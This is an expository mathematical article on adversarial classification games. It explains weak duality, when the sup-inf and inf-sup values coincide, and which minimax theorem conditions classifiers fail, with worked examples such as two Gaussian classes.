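# The sup-inf and inf-sup values of adversarial classification games, and when they are equal

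## What is the game, and what are its two values?

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies classifiers whose inputs an opponent can tamper with. A classifier is a rule that gives every input a label, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. Neural networks label ordinary inputs well but can fail on inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists cases from the physical world: stickers that fool stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear.

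Theorists model adversarial classification as a zero-sum game in which a defender picks the classifier to minimize the error rate and an attacker moves the inputs to maximize it. If the attacker commits first and the defender adapts, the resulting error rate is the sup-inf value. If the defender commits first, it is the inf-sup value. Moving second is an advantage when the two values differ, but not when they are equal. In the equal case, the strongest attack determines exactly how low the defender can keep the error rate.

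### Loss, budget and adversarial risk

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its true label, and $P$ the distribution of the pairs $(x,y)$. The 0–1 loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ of a classifier $f$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average loss over $P$ is the error rate of $f$.

The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, called the budget. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical budget, or about 8 steps on a scale of 255, when distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Attacks within this budget can reduce accuracy. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites 71% accuracy for a leading robust method under attack at this budget, compared with more than 99% for another method without an attacker.

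The label stays as it was. An attack succeeds if the classifier's answer at $x'$ differs from the label that belonged to $x$. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that under this convention even a perfect classifier can make errors once an attacker is present. An error rate of zero is possible only if the classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the attacker can bring an input from each class to the same spot. (Other definitions compare the answer at $x'$ with the true label at $x'$, and there a perfect classifier always scores zero.)

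The supremum of a set of numbers, written sup, is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. It is the maximum if the set has one. The set 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on has no maximum, but its supremum is 1/3. The infimum, written inf, is the largest number that no member falls below. A player with infinitely many options may have no best move, only moves whose payoffs get arbitrarily close to a limit, and the formulas use sup and inf to denote that limit.

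The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected loss when the attacker moves every input to the worst place within the budget:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Suppose the data consist of four points on a line, each with probability 1/4: class 0 at −1 and −0.2, and class 1 at 0.3 and 2. The attacker can move each point by at most 0.3, which is the budget. A classifier that answers 1 from 0 upwards makes no errors on the original data. Under attack, it misclassifies the point at −0.2, which the attacker can move to 0.1, but it still classifies the point at 0.3 correctly, because the attacker can move that point only as far left as 0. Its adversarial risk is therefore 1/4. Raising the threshold to 0.05 leaves ordinary accuracy perfect, but the attacker can now move both middle points across the threshold, so the adversarial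 risk rises to 1/2.

### An attacker who chooses a distribution

In the formula above, the attacker moves last, attacking each point separately with knowledge of $f$. This gives no obvious way to let the attacker go first, which requires describing an attack so that it can be fixed before the classifier is chosen. The natural way to do this is to represent the attack by the distribution of the data after it.

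Picture the inputs of one class as a heap of sand. A transport plan (the technical term is a coupling) says which grain goes where in order to turn the heap $\mu$ into the heap $\mu'$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(\mu,\mu')$ is the length of the longest trip in the plan that keeps the longest trip as short as possible:

$$W_\infty(\mu,\mu')=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi} d(x,x').$$

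Here $\pi$ ranges over all transport plans from $\mu$ to $\mu'$, and "ess sup" is a supremum that ignores sets of probability zero under $\pi$. The attack set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ contains every distribution $Q$ that the attacker can reach from $P$ by moving each class's distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in $W_\infty$ distance. The attacker cannot change labels, so the share of each class in the data stays the same.

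For a fixed classifier, choosing the worst distribution in this set does exactly as much harm as moving each point to its worst place. The underlying lemma concerns a single class with distribution $\mu$ and a function $g(x)$, which stands for the loss at $x$:

$$\int \sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} g(x')\,d\mu(x)\;=\;\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\mu')\le\varepsilon}\int g\,d\mu'.$$

Pydi and Jog (2019) proved that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. They stated the lemma under weaker conditions in their 2022 paper, as did Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*.

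We prove the two inequalities separately. For any $\mu'$ in the ball, some transport plan carries $\mu$ to $\mu'$ without moving any mass farther than $\varepsilon$. Mass that starts at $x$ therefore ends at a point where $g$ is no larger than its supremum over the points within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Averaging over all the mass shows that the right-hand side is at most the left. For the reverse inequality, pick $\delta>0$ and send each $x$ to a point $m(x)$ within distance $\varepsilon$ where $g$ is within $\delta$ of that supremum. The resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its average loss is at most $\delta$ below the left-hand side. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the two sides are equal. With the 0–1 loss, $\delta$ is unnecessary because a supremum over zeros and ones is always a maximum.

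Even if a region is a Borel set, the set of inputs that an attacker can push into it may not be one. Pydi and Jog show that this set of inputs always belongs to a slightly larger family of sets on which the probabilities are still well defined.

The choice of $W_\infty$ matters because the more familiar Wasserstein distances limit only an average of the distances that points move, which makes the attacker at least as strong and sometimes much stronger. Suppose every input lies at distance 1 from the nearest point with the wrong label, and the budget is 0.5. An attacker who must respect the budget at each point cannot cause any errors, but one who must respect it only on average can move half of the inputs by 1, leave the rest in place, and produce an error rate of 1/2.

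### Two orders of play

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of classifiers that the defender may use, and $R(f,Q)$ for the error rate of $f$ on the distribution $Q$. This error rate is the payoff of the game. The lemma, applied to each class in turn, gives $R_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}R(f,Q)$, and the two values are

$$\text{attacker-first:}\quad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f,Q),\qquad\qquad \text{defender-first:}\quad \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} R(f,Q).$$

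The outer symbol belongs to the player who moves first. The inner player optimizes separately for each possible first move, so the reply can depend on that move.

In the attacker-first game, the attacker knows $P$ and $\mathcal{F}$ but must choose one attacked distribution $Q$ without knowing the classifier. The defender then learns $Q$, including how common each label is at each location, and picks the best classifier for it. The classifier still receives only $x'$, not the original input. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every classifier, the defender can achieve the Bayes error of $Q$, the smallest error rate any classifier can reach on it. The attacker-first value therefore measures the harm that one attack can guarantee against all classifiers. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this kind of reasoning explains transfer attacks, which work on models the attacker has never seen.

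In the defender-first game, the attacker knows the classifier exactly, along with each input and its label. Security work usually assumes this, since a deployed system stays fixed while attackers probe it. The defender-first value is the lowest adversarial risk over $\mathcal{F}$, also called the optimal adversarial risk. It is never smaller than the attacker-first value.

The defender-first value depends on $\mathcal{F}$. Enlarging this set can lower the value but never raise it, so the value with all classifiers allowed is a lower bound for every narrower family, including neural networks. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses this bound as a benchmark. The paper writes the attacker's budget as a penalty on movement that is zero up to a distance of $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond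 it, which describes the same attacker.

A three-point example shows both calculations. Class 1 has probability 1/2, all at 0. Class 0 has probability 1/4 at −1 and 1/4 at 1. The budget is 1/2, so inputs from different classes can be moved to the same point only at −1/2 and 1/2.

- Defender first: a classifier that answers 1 at both meeting places loses all of class 0, which costs 1/2. If it answers 0 at either of them, the attacker sends class 1 there, which also costs at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers 0 achieves exactly 1/2, and this is the value.
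- Attacker first: the attacker sends half of class 1 to −1/2 and half to 1/2, and brings the two class 0 points in to meet them. Each meeting place then holds the two classes in equal amounts, and every classifier errs half the time. The value is again 1/2.

The attacker had to split the mass at 0 between two destinations. Against a known classifier, splitting never helps, because one destination is always at least as good as the other. But an attacker who moves first and has to send all of class 1 to one place can confuse class 1 with only one of the class 0 points, and the Bayes error drops to 1/4. If the attack set did not allow splitting, the two values would differ in this example.

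### Two bell curves

The standard continuous example has two equally likely classes of points on the real line. Class 0 follows $N(-1,1)$, the normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and class 1 follows $N(1,1)$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is less than $t$. With no attacker, the best classifier predicts class 1 for positive points and class 0 for negative points, and its error rate is $\Phi(-1)\approx 0.159$.

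Now suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.5 and the threshold stays at 0. The attacker can get a class 0 input misclassified by moving it to 0, which is possible if the input starts at −0.5 or higher. This has probability $\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.309$. By symmetry, the probability is the same for class 1, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.309.

If the attacker shifts all of class 0 right by 0.5 and all of class 1 left by 0.5, the data follow $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$. The two densities still cross at 0, so the threshold at 0 is still the best classifier, and its error rate is again $\Phi(-0.5)$.

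These two calculations show that the defender-first and attacker-first values are both 0.309. If the defender goes first, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.309, because the attacker can use the shift, and the threshold at 0 achieves exactly that risk. If the attacker goes first, the shift guarantees a risk of at least 0.309, and no attack can guarantee more, because the defender can always reply with the threshold at 0.

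Pydi and Jog give the general formula. For means $\mu_0<\mu_1$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal adversarial risk is $\Phi\big(-(\tfrac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{2}-\varepsilon)/\sigma\big)$ when the budget $\varepsilon$ is below half the distance between the means. Once the budget reaches that value, which is 1 for the two classes here, the attacker can make the two distributions identical, and the risk is 1/2.

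| Budget | Adversarial risk of the threshold at 0 | Both values of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the threshold is worse than always giving the same answer. Frank confirms that the midpoint threshold is optimal exactly when the budget is at most half the distance between the means.

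Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as trivial and even pathological. The attacker moves every point by the full budget, including points that were already misclassified and points too far away to flip. Moving those points doesn't raise the error rate of a classifier known to have its threshold at 0. The attacker could instead shift only the class 0 inputs between −0.5 and 0 up by 0.5 and the class 1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 down by 0.5, and the classifier's error rate would still be 0.309.

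However, the economical attack is poor as a first move, because it leaves only class 1 between −0.5 and 0, and only class 0 between 0 and 0.5. A defender who sees this swaps the labels on those intervals and reduces the error rate to $\Phi(-1.5)\approx 0.067$, less than half the rate with no attacker. The seemingly pointless moves prevent the defender from doing this.

An attack can therefore be a perfect reply to one classifier and still be a bad choice when the attacker must move first. For the bell curves, one attack is good in both roles, and Pydi and Jog proved that the two values are equal for any two classes in Euclidean space if the defender may use any classifier. The definitions alone do not guarantee this equality. Pinot and colleagues, who restrict the defender to classifiers with a continuous score, warn when they set up the game that "the sup-inf and inf-sup problems do not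 necessarily coincide".

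## Why is the attacker-first value never the larger one?

If the two values of the game differ, the defender-first value is larger. The proof takes a few lines and works for every data distribution, loss and set of classifiers.

### The proof

Pick any classifier $f_0$ from $\mathcal{F}$ and any distribution $Q_0$ from the attack set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$. Then

$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f,Q_0)\;\le\; R(f_0,Q_0)\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} R(f_0,Q).$$

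The left-hand side is the error rate after the defender's best reply to $Q_0$. It is at most the error rate of $f_0$ against $Q_0$, because $f_0$ is one of the possible replies. The right-hand side is the error rate after the attacker's best reply to $f_0$. It is at least the error rate of $f_0$ against $Q_0$, because $Q_0$ is one of the possible attacks.

Now drop the middle term. The left-hand number depends only on $Q_0$ and the right-hand number only on $f_0$, and the first is at most the second for every pair. Hold $f_0$ fixed and let $Q_0$ run through the attack set. The right-hand number doesn't change, and it is at least as large as every left-hand number, so it is at least as large as their supremum, which is the attacker-first value. This is true for each $f_0$. The attacker-first value is therefore a number that no right-hand number falls below, and neither does their infimum,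 which is the defender-first value:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f,Q)\;\le\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} R(f,Q).$$

Mathematicians call this inequality weak duality. Strong duality means the two sides are equal. The duality gap, or simply the gap, is the right side minus the left.

The proof requires only that $R(f,Q)$ be a definite number for every classifier $f$ and distribution $Q$. For the 0–1 loss, this holds if the region where $f$ gives each label is a Borel set, because $Q$ then assigns that region a probability. The proof doesn't use convexity, continuity, the distance, the number of classes or the size of either set. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* states the inequality for an arbitrary function of two vectors, and the same argument works for a classifier and a distribution.

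The attacker-first value is also a lower bound on adversarial risk in its original form, where the attacker moves each point separately. The proof needs only the easier half of the lemma on the two kinds of attacker, namely that no distribution in the attack set does more harm than moving every point to its worst place. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove weak duality this way for two classes when every Borel classifier is allowed. In their last step, the defender chooses the more common label at each location, which gives the Bayes error of the attacked data. In their 2022 paper, they had used the same swap of sup and inf to obtain lower bounds for losses other than the 0–1 loss.

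### What the gap measures

The gap is what the second mover gains from seeing the first move. Moving second instead of first lets an attacker raise the error rate by the size of the gap, or a defender lower it by the same amount. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani also treat the gap as the benefit of committing last. In their games the gap is zero between two single players but can be positive between larger teams.

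Weak duality also turns any single attack into a lower bound. If the best reply to $Q_0$ has an error rate of 0.2, then every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an adversarial risk of at least 0.2, including classifiers that nobody has trained yet. Similarly, the adversarial risk of any single classifier is an upper bound on both values. One attack and one classifier together therefore bracket the game:

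$$\inf_{f}R(f,Q_0)\;\le\;\text{attacker-first}\;\le\;\text{defender-first}\;\le\;\sup_{Q}R(f_0,Q).$$

If the two ends meet, both values equal that number, and neither player could have chosen better.

The two bell curves from the previous section, with a budget of 0.5, show how much the quality of the bound depends on the attack:

| Attack | Lower bound on every classifier's adversarial risk |
|---|---|
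| Move only the points that flip at threshold 0 | 0.067 |
| Move nothing | 0.159 |
| Shift each class by 0.25 towards the other | 0.227 |
| Shift each class by 0.5 towards the other | 0.309 |

All four bounds are correct, but only the last is tight. Suppose someone has a classifier with its threshold at 0.2 and doesn't know that 0 is optimal. Its adversarial risk is 0.312, so by the bound in the last row, no classifier of any kind can improve on it by more than 0.004.

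The lower bound requires the error rate of the best reply to the attack, or a number known to be no larger. The error rate of one trained network on the attacked data, or even of ten, is not enough, since another classifier might do better. The Bayes error of the attacked data always gives a valid lower bound, and researchers use it to compute limits for real data sets.

### Two classifiers and four values

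Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example in which the order of play matters. The data are the three points of the earlier example with the labels renamed: label −1 has probability 1/2 at 0, and label +1 has probability 1/4 at each of −1 and 1. The budget is now 1 instead of 1/2, and the defender has only two classifiers, the signs of

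$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12.$$

The classifier $f_1$ outputs +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, and $f_2$ outputs +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. A score of exactly 0 counts as an error for either label, but the results below do not depend on this rule. With no attacker, each classifier has an error rate of 1/4, because $f_1$ misclassifies the point at 1 and $f_2$ misclassifies the point at −1.

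The attacker does best to move both +1 points to 0, where both classifiers output −1. This adds 1/2 to the error rate whichever classifier the defender uses. If the label −1 mass at 0 moves to −1, only $f_1$ misclassifies it; if it moves to 1, only $f_2$ does. No location makes both classifiers misclassify it, so the attacker then chooses how much of this mass to move left and how much to move right. The table gives the error rates, all with the +1 points at 0.

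| Classifier | All of label −1 goes left | All of it goes right | Half goes each way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Fair coin between $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The value of the game depends on who moves first and on whether that player may randomize:

- Attacker first, without splitting: all of the label −1 mass goes to one side, and the defender replies with the classifier that it doesn't fool. The value is 1/2.
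- Attacker first, with splitting: sending half each way produces an error rate of 3/4 against either classifier. With an uneven split, the defender would pick the classifier that the smaller part fools, so 3/4 is the value.
- Defender first, with a mixture: the attacker knows the odds of the coin but not how it lands. Against a fair coin, either destination works half the time, and the value is 3/4. A biased coin is worse, because the attacker can target the likelier classifier.
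- Defender first, with a single classifier: the attacker fools it on every point, and the value is 1.

The step from 1/2 to 3/4 comes from the attacker's restriction to unsplit moves, and the step from 3/4 to 1 comes from the defender's restriction to a single classifier. Weak duality alone shows only that the second value cannot exceed the third. They are equal by a theorem of Meunier and colleagues on mixtures. The attack set defined here allows splitting, so for the two deterministic classifiers the attacker-first value is 3/4 and the defender-first value is 1, a gap of 1/4.

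Randomizing can help only a player whose opponent sees the choice and responds to it, so letting the second mover randomize would not change any of the four numbers. Against a known distribution, a mixture's error rate is an average of its classifiers' error rates, and at least one of those classifiers does no worse than the average. The attacker gains nothing by splitting against a known mixture, just as against a known classifier.

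If neither player randomizes and each keeps replying to the other's last move, their choices never settle. The attacker moves the label −1 mass to the left to beat $f_1$, the defender switches to $f_2$, the attacker moves it to the right, and the defender switches back to $f_1$. The error rate alternates between 1 and 1/2.

The ban on splitting matters here only because half of the data sits at exactly one point. If the data with label −1 were spread evenly over a very short interval around 0, the attacker could move the points in the left half to the left and those in the right half to the right. Each point would then have a single destination, and the attack would still guarantee 3/4.

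### Adding a classifier that ignores its input

With the same data and budget, the gap disappears if the defender can also use the two constant classifiers, "always −1" and "always +1". Each is wrong on exactly one class, whatever the attacker does, so each has an adversarial risk of 1/2, and the defender-first value is at most 1/2. An attacker who goes first can move all three points to 0, where the two labels are equally common and every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2, so the attacker-first value is at least 1/2. By weak duality, both values are exactly 1/2.

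This weakens the example as an argument for randomized classifiers. The coin flip improves on $f_1$ and $f_2$, but it is worse than ignoring the input. The example still shows how a small set of classifiers can create a gap that a larger set removes.

The example also shows why a lower bound must be stated for a specific set of classifiers. The attack that moves half of the label −1 mass in each direction shows that $f_1$, $f_2$ and all their mixtures have an adversarial risk of at least 3/4. The constant classifiers are not in that set, and their adversarial risk is only 1/2.

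The gap depends on the attacker's budget as well as the set of classifiers. If we again allow only $f_1$ and $f_2$ but reduce the budget to 0.4, no point can cross −1/2 or 1/2, so each classifier has an error rate of 1/4 under every attack. Both values are then 1/4, and there is no gap.

### A gap is not the same as a missing optimum

A gap is a difference between the two values. An optimum is missing when a player can approach a value but no move reaches it. Either can occur without the other.

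In the game with only $f_1$ and $f_2$ and a budget of 1, the two values differ even though both players have optimal strategies. The defender attains the defender-first value of 1 with either classifier, and the attacker attains the attacker-first value of 3/4 by sending half of the label −1 mass in each direction.

In the opposite case, the two values are equal but the defender has no best classifier. This happens with the bell curves at a budget of 0.5 if the defender can use any threshold greater than 0. The adversarial risk is 0.3120 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.3094 at 0.1 and 0.3085 at 0.01. It approaches $\Phi(-0.5)$ without reaching it, so no threshold is best. If the attacker goes first and shifts both classes by the full budget, the defender's error rate approaches the same limit, so the two values are equal. Allowing a threshold of 0 would give the defender a best classifier without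 changing either value.

Losses used in training can cause the same problem. The exponential loss of a score $\alpha$ on an input labeled +1 is $e^{-\alpha}$. If every input has that label, the defender can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0 by raising the score, but no finite score makes it 0. Frank and Niles-Weed allow infinite scores where they need a minimizer to exist, and they prove that this doesn't change the infimum of the adversarial risk.

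The two complications have different consequences for how close the players can come to an equilibrium. At any pair $(f_0,Q_0)$, each player might gain something by switching while the other stays put. The two possible gains add up to at least the gap:

$$\big[\sup_{Q}R(f_0,Q)-R(f_0,Q_0)\big]+\big[R(f_0,Q_0)-\inf_{f}R(f,Q_0)\big]\;\ge\;\text{gap}.$$

When the two gains are added, the middle terms cancel. This leaves a number that is at least the defender-first value, minus one that is at most the attacker-first value, so the sum is at least the difference between the two values. In the game with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the gains therefore add up to at least 1/4 at every pair. In the bell-curve game without the threshold at 0, they add up to less than 0.00001 when a threshold of 0.01 is paired with the full shift, and smaller thresholds reduce the sum further.

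A pair of moves from which neither player can gain more than a small amount $\delta$ by switching is an approximate equilibrium. If the gap is zero, such pairs exist for every positive $\delta$, even when an exact equilibrium does not. In the setting of Meunier and colleagues, the attacker always has an optimal attack, but the defender may have no optimal mixture unless, for example, it mixes only finitely many classifiers. For two classes with every classifier allowed, Pydi and Jog prove that both players have optimal moves in Euclidean space. They also prove that the values are equal in more general spaces where every pair of points has a midpoint, but there they do not guarantee that an optimal classifier exists.

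## What does the minimax theorem require, and where do classifiers fall short?

Weak duality holds for every payoff, but the two values are equal only under extra conditions. A theorem that gives such conditions is called a minimax theorem. The best known are by John von Neumann (1928), Ky Fan (1953) and Maurice Sion (1958). In adversarial classification, the attacker's side satisfies their conditions under mild assumptions, but the defender's side usually does not if the classifiers are deterministic and the payoff is the error rate.

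### Three minimax theorems

Von Neumann's theorem is about games in which each player has a finite list of moves and may choose among them at random. Let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff when the maximizing player picks move $i$ and the minimizing player picks move $j$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities they use. Then

$$\max_p\min_q\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,a_{ij}\;=\;\min_q\max_p\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,a_{ij}.$$

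The theorem holds for any numbers $a_{ij}$. However, it doesn't cover games with infinitely many attacks or classifiers, or games where the defender must pick a single classifier.

Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, removed both restrictions by putting conditions on the payoff instead. His version has the compact set on the minimizing side. With the roles swapped to suit this game, the conditions are:

- The attack set is compact, and for each classifier the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the attack.
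- For any two attacks and any weights, some attack does at least as much harm to every classifier as the weighted average of the two.
- For any two classifiers and any weights, some classifier has an error rate no higher than their weighted average against every attack.

The two values are then equal, and the attacker has an optimal attack. Here, compact means that every sequence of attacks has a subsequence that converges to an attack in the set. Upper semicontinuous means that the payoff can jump up but not down in the limit of such a sequence. The last two conditions don't require a way to add or average moves. In game terms, Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002) explain in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, they mean that for every mixed strategy there is a pure one that does at least as well. The paper also derives Fan's theorem from von Neumann's using only elementary facts about compact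 sets.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, assumed less about the shape of the payoff and more about its continuity. The sets of classifiers and attacks must both be convex, so that each contains the line segment between any two of its members, and at least one must be compact. The payoff must be quasi-convex in the classifier, which means that for every number $c$, the classifiers with a payoff of at most $c$ form a convex set. If the classifier has one numerical parameter, that set must be an interval. The payoff must also be quasi-concave in the attack, which means that for every $c$, the attacks with a payoff of at least $c$ form a convex set. It must be upper semicontinuous in the attack and lower semicontinuous in the classifier. The latter means that the payoff never jumps up in the limit of a sequence of classifiers.

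Sion gives an example in which the gap between the sup-inf and inf-sup values depends on the payoff at a single point. The maximizer picks $\mu$ and the minimizer picks $\nu$, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if $\nu=0$ and $\mu<1/2$, or if $\nu=1$ and $\mu\ge 1/2$, and it is 1 otherwise. A minimizer who moves second can always get 0, so the sup-inf value is 0. A maximizer who moves second can always get 1, so the inf-sup value is 1. The only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity in $\mu$ when $\nu=1$, where the payoff drops from 1 to 0 at $\mu=1/2$. If the payoff at that point were 1, the maximizer could play $\mu=1/2$ and get 1 against every $\nu$, so both values would be 1.

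### What the hypotheses do in the proof

In his proof, Fan picks a number $c$ slightly above the attacker-first value and looks for one classifier with an error rate below $c$ against every attack. If one exists for every such $c$, the defender-first value can't exceed the attacker-first value, so by weak duality the two are equal.

The proof first uses compactness to reduce the problem to finitely many classifiers. For each classifier $f$, consider the set of attacks with $R(f,Q)\ge c$. No attack guarantees the attacker an error rate of at least $c$, so no attack belongs to all of these sets. Each set is closed because $R(f,Q)$ is upper semicontinuous in $Q$. Since the space of attacks is compact, some finite number of these sets also have no attack in common. So there is a finite list of classifiers such that every attack leaves at least one of them with an error rate below $c$.

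The next step is to find weights for the list. With two classifiers, plot each attack as the point $(R(f_1,Q),R(f_2,Q))$. None of these points lies in the quadrant where both coordinates are at least $c$. Since the attacker can average attacks, a straight line separates the points from the quadrant, and its slope gives a weight $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda R(f_1,Q)+(1-\lambda)R(f_2,Q)<c\qquad\text{for every attack }Q.$$

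(Fan finds the weight by comparing ratios instead of drawing a line, and handles longer lists by induction.) The condition on the defender's side then guarantees that a single classifier does at least as well as the weighted pair against every attack.

In the earlier game with $f_1$ and $f_2$, where the values are 3/4 and 1, only the final step fails, where a single classifier must replace the weighted average. Let $c=0.8$. With the fair coin's equal weights, the average error rate is at most 3/4 against every attack, which is below $c$. But each classifier alone has an error rate of 1, which is above $c$, when the attack moves all the label −1 mass to the side that fools it.

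### Naming the larger integer

A simple game shows why compactness matters. Each player names a positive integer, and the larger integer wins. The payoff is 1 if the maximizer wins, 0 if the minimizer wins and 1/2 for a tie. Both players may randomize, so both sets of strategies are convex and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

Suppose the maximizer commits to any distribution over the integers. At least 99.9% of its probability lies below some integer $N$, so the minimizer can choose $N$ and keep the payoff to at most 0.001. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so the sup-inf value is 0. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the inf-sup value is 1. Randomizing therefore does not reduce the gap between the two values, which is the largest possible for a payoff between 0 and 1.

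The strategies "always name 1", "always name 2" and so on have no convergent subsequence, because the probability moves off to infinity. The proof therefore fails at its first step. No finite list of replies keeps the payoff low against every strategy of the maximizer, who can name a number larger than any on the list.

The minimax theorem requires only one player's strategy set to be compact. Suppose two players each name a number, and the larger number wins. If the maximizer may not go above 100 but the minimizer has no limit, the minimizer can win by naming 101, whoever moves first, so the sup-inf and inf-sup values are both 0. If neither player may go above 100, both name 100 and tie, so both values are 1/2.

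The same thing can happen with classifiers. Let the inputs be the positive integers, with any two at distance 1, and let the attacker's budget be 1. Every data point is the input 1 with the label "+". The classifier $f_n$ assigns "+" to inputs up to $n$ and "−" to larger ones, and the defender may use any mixture of these classifiers. An attacker who moves the input to $i$ fools $f_n$ exactly when $i>n$. If the attacker goes first, the defender can choose $n$ large enough to bring the error rate as close to 0 as desired, so the sup-inf value is 0. If the defender goes first, the attacker can choose $i$ large enough to bring the error rate as close to 1 as desired, so the inf-sup value is 1.

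In this space, a closed ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many points that are all equally far apart, so it isn't compact. An image with a fixed number of pixels, however, is a point in ordinary Euclidean space, where every closed ball is compact.

### The attacker's side meets the conditions

Meunier and colleagues check the attacker's side in detail. The attack set is easily shown to be convex. Suppose two transport plans turn the data into $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ respectively, and neither moves any mass farther than $\varepsilon$ or changes its label. If the attacker applies the first plan to a share $\lambda$ of the mass at every point and the second plan to the rest, the result is $\lambda Q_1+(1-\lambda)Q_2$. This combined plan also keeps every label and moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, so the resulting distribution is in the attack set.

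This argument depends on the attacker being able to split the mass at a point. An attacker who must send all of it to one place can't carry out a combination of two plans that send it to different places. Pinot and colleagues study a game with this restriction and with deterministic classifiers, and they note that the theorems of Nash and Sion don't apply to it.

Compactness is harder to prove. Convergence here means weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Most of the original data, say 99.9%, lies in some compact region. If closed balls in the input space are compact, enlarging this region by $\varepsilon$ in every direction gives another compact region, and every attack leaves at least 99.9% of the mass inside it. Unlike in the integer game, no mass can escape to infinity, so by Prokhorov's theorem every sequence of attacks has a convergent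 subsequence.

The limit is itself an allowed attack. The transport plans behind the attacks also have a convergent subsequence, and since each plan moves mass by at most $\varepsilon$, so does their limit. This argument would fail if the rule were "less than $\varepsilon$", because moves of $0.9\varepsilon$, $0.99\varepsilon$ and so on converge to a move of exactly $\varepsilon$.

The payoff is linear in the attack, because the error rate on $\lambda Q_1+(1-\lambda)Q_2$ is the same weighted average of the error rates on $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Whether it is also upper semicontinuous depends on how the classifier labels points with a score of exactly 0. Suppose it answers "+" for scores above 0 and "−" otherwise. If an attacker moves a "−" point toward the boundary from the "+" side, the classifier mislabels the point until it reaches the boundary, where the label becomes correct. The payoff drops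 in the limit, so it is not upper semicontinuous.

Meunier and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The 0–1 loss meets both conditions if the score is continuous in the input and a score of exactly 0 counts as an error for either label.

### The defender's side does not

In this example, each classifier answers "+" above a threshold $t$ and "−" otherwise. The data are a "+" point at 1 and a "−" point at 2, each with probability 1/2.

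| Threshold | Answer at 1 (true label +) | Answer at 2 (true label −) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t<1$ | + | + | 1/2 |
| $1\le t<2$ | − | + | 1 |
| $t\ge 2$ | − | − | 1/2 |

The thresholds with an error rate of at most 1/2 are those below 1 and those from 2 upwards. They don't form an interval, so the error rate is not quasi-convex in $t$, and therefore not convex.

The underlying problem is that averaging parameters is different from mixing predictions. The thresholds 0 and 3 each have an error rate of 1/2, and so does a coin flip between them, but the average threshold, 1.5, gets both points wrong. Similarly, the scores of $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the earlier game have the form $wx-\tfrac12$, with slopes $w=-1$ and $w=1$. The average slope, 0, gives the classifier that always answers −1, and its error rate on the unattacked data is twice that of $f_1$ or $f_2$.

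Thresholds also violate Sion's continuity conditions, whichever way ties count. For a "+" point at $x$, if a tie counts as an error, the loss is 0 for every $t<x$ but 1 at $t=x$, so it isn't lower semicontinuous in the threshold. If a tie counts as correct, the loss isn't upper semicontinuous in the attack. Fan's theorem needs continuity only on the attacker's side, so the tie rule of Meunier and colleagues satisfies its continuity condition.

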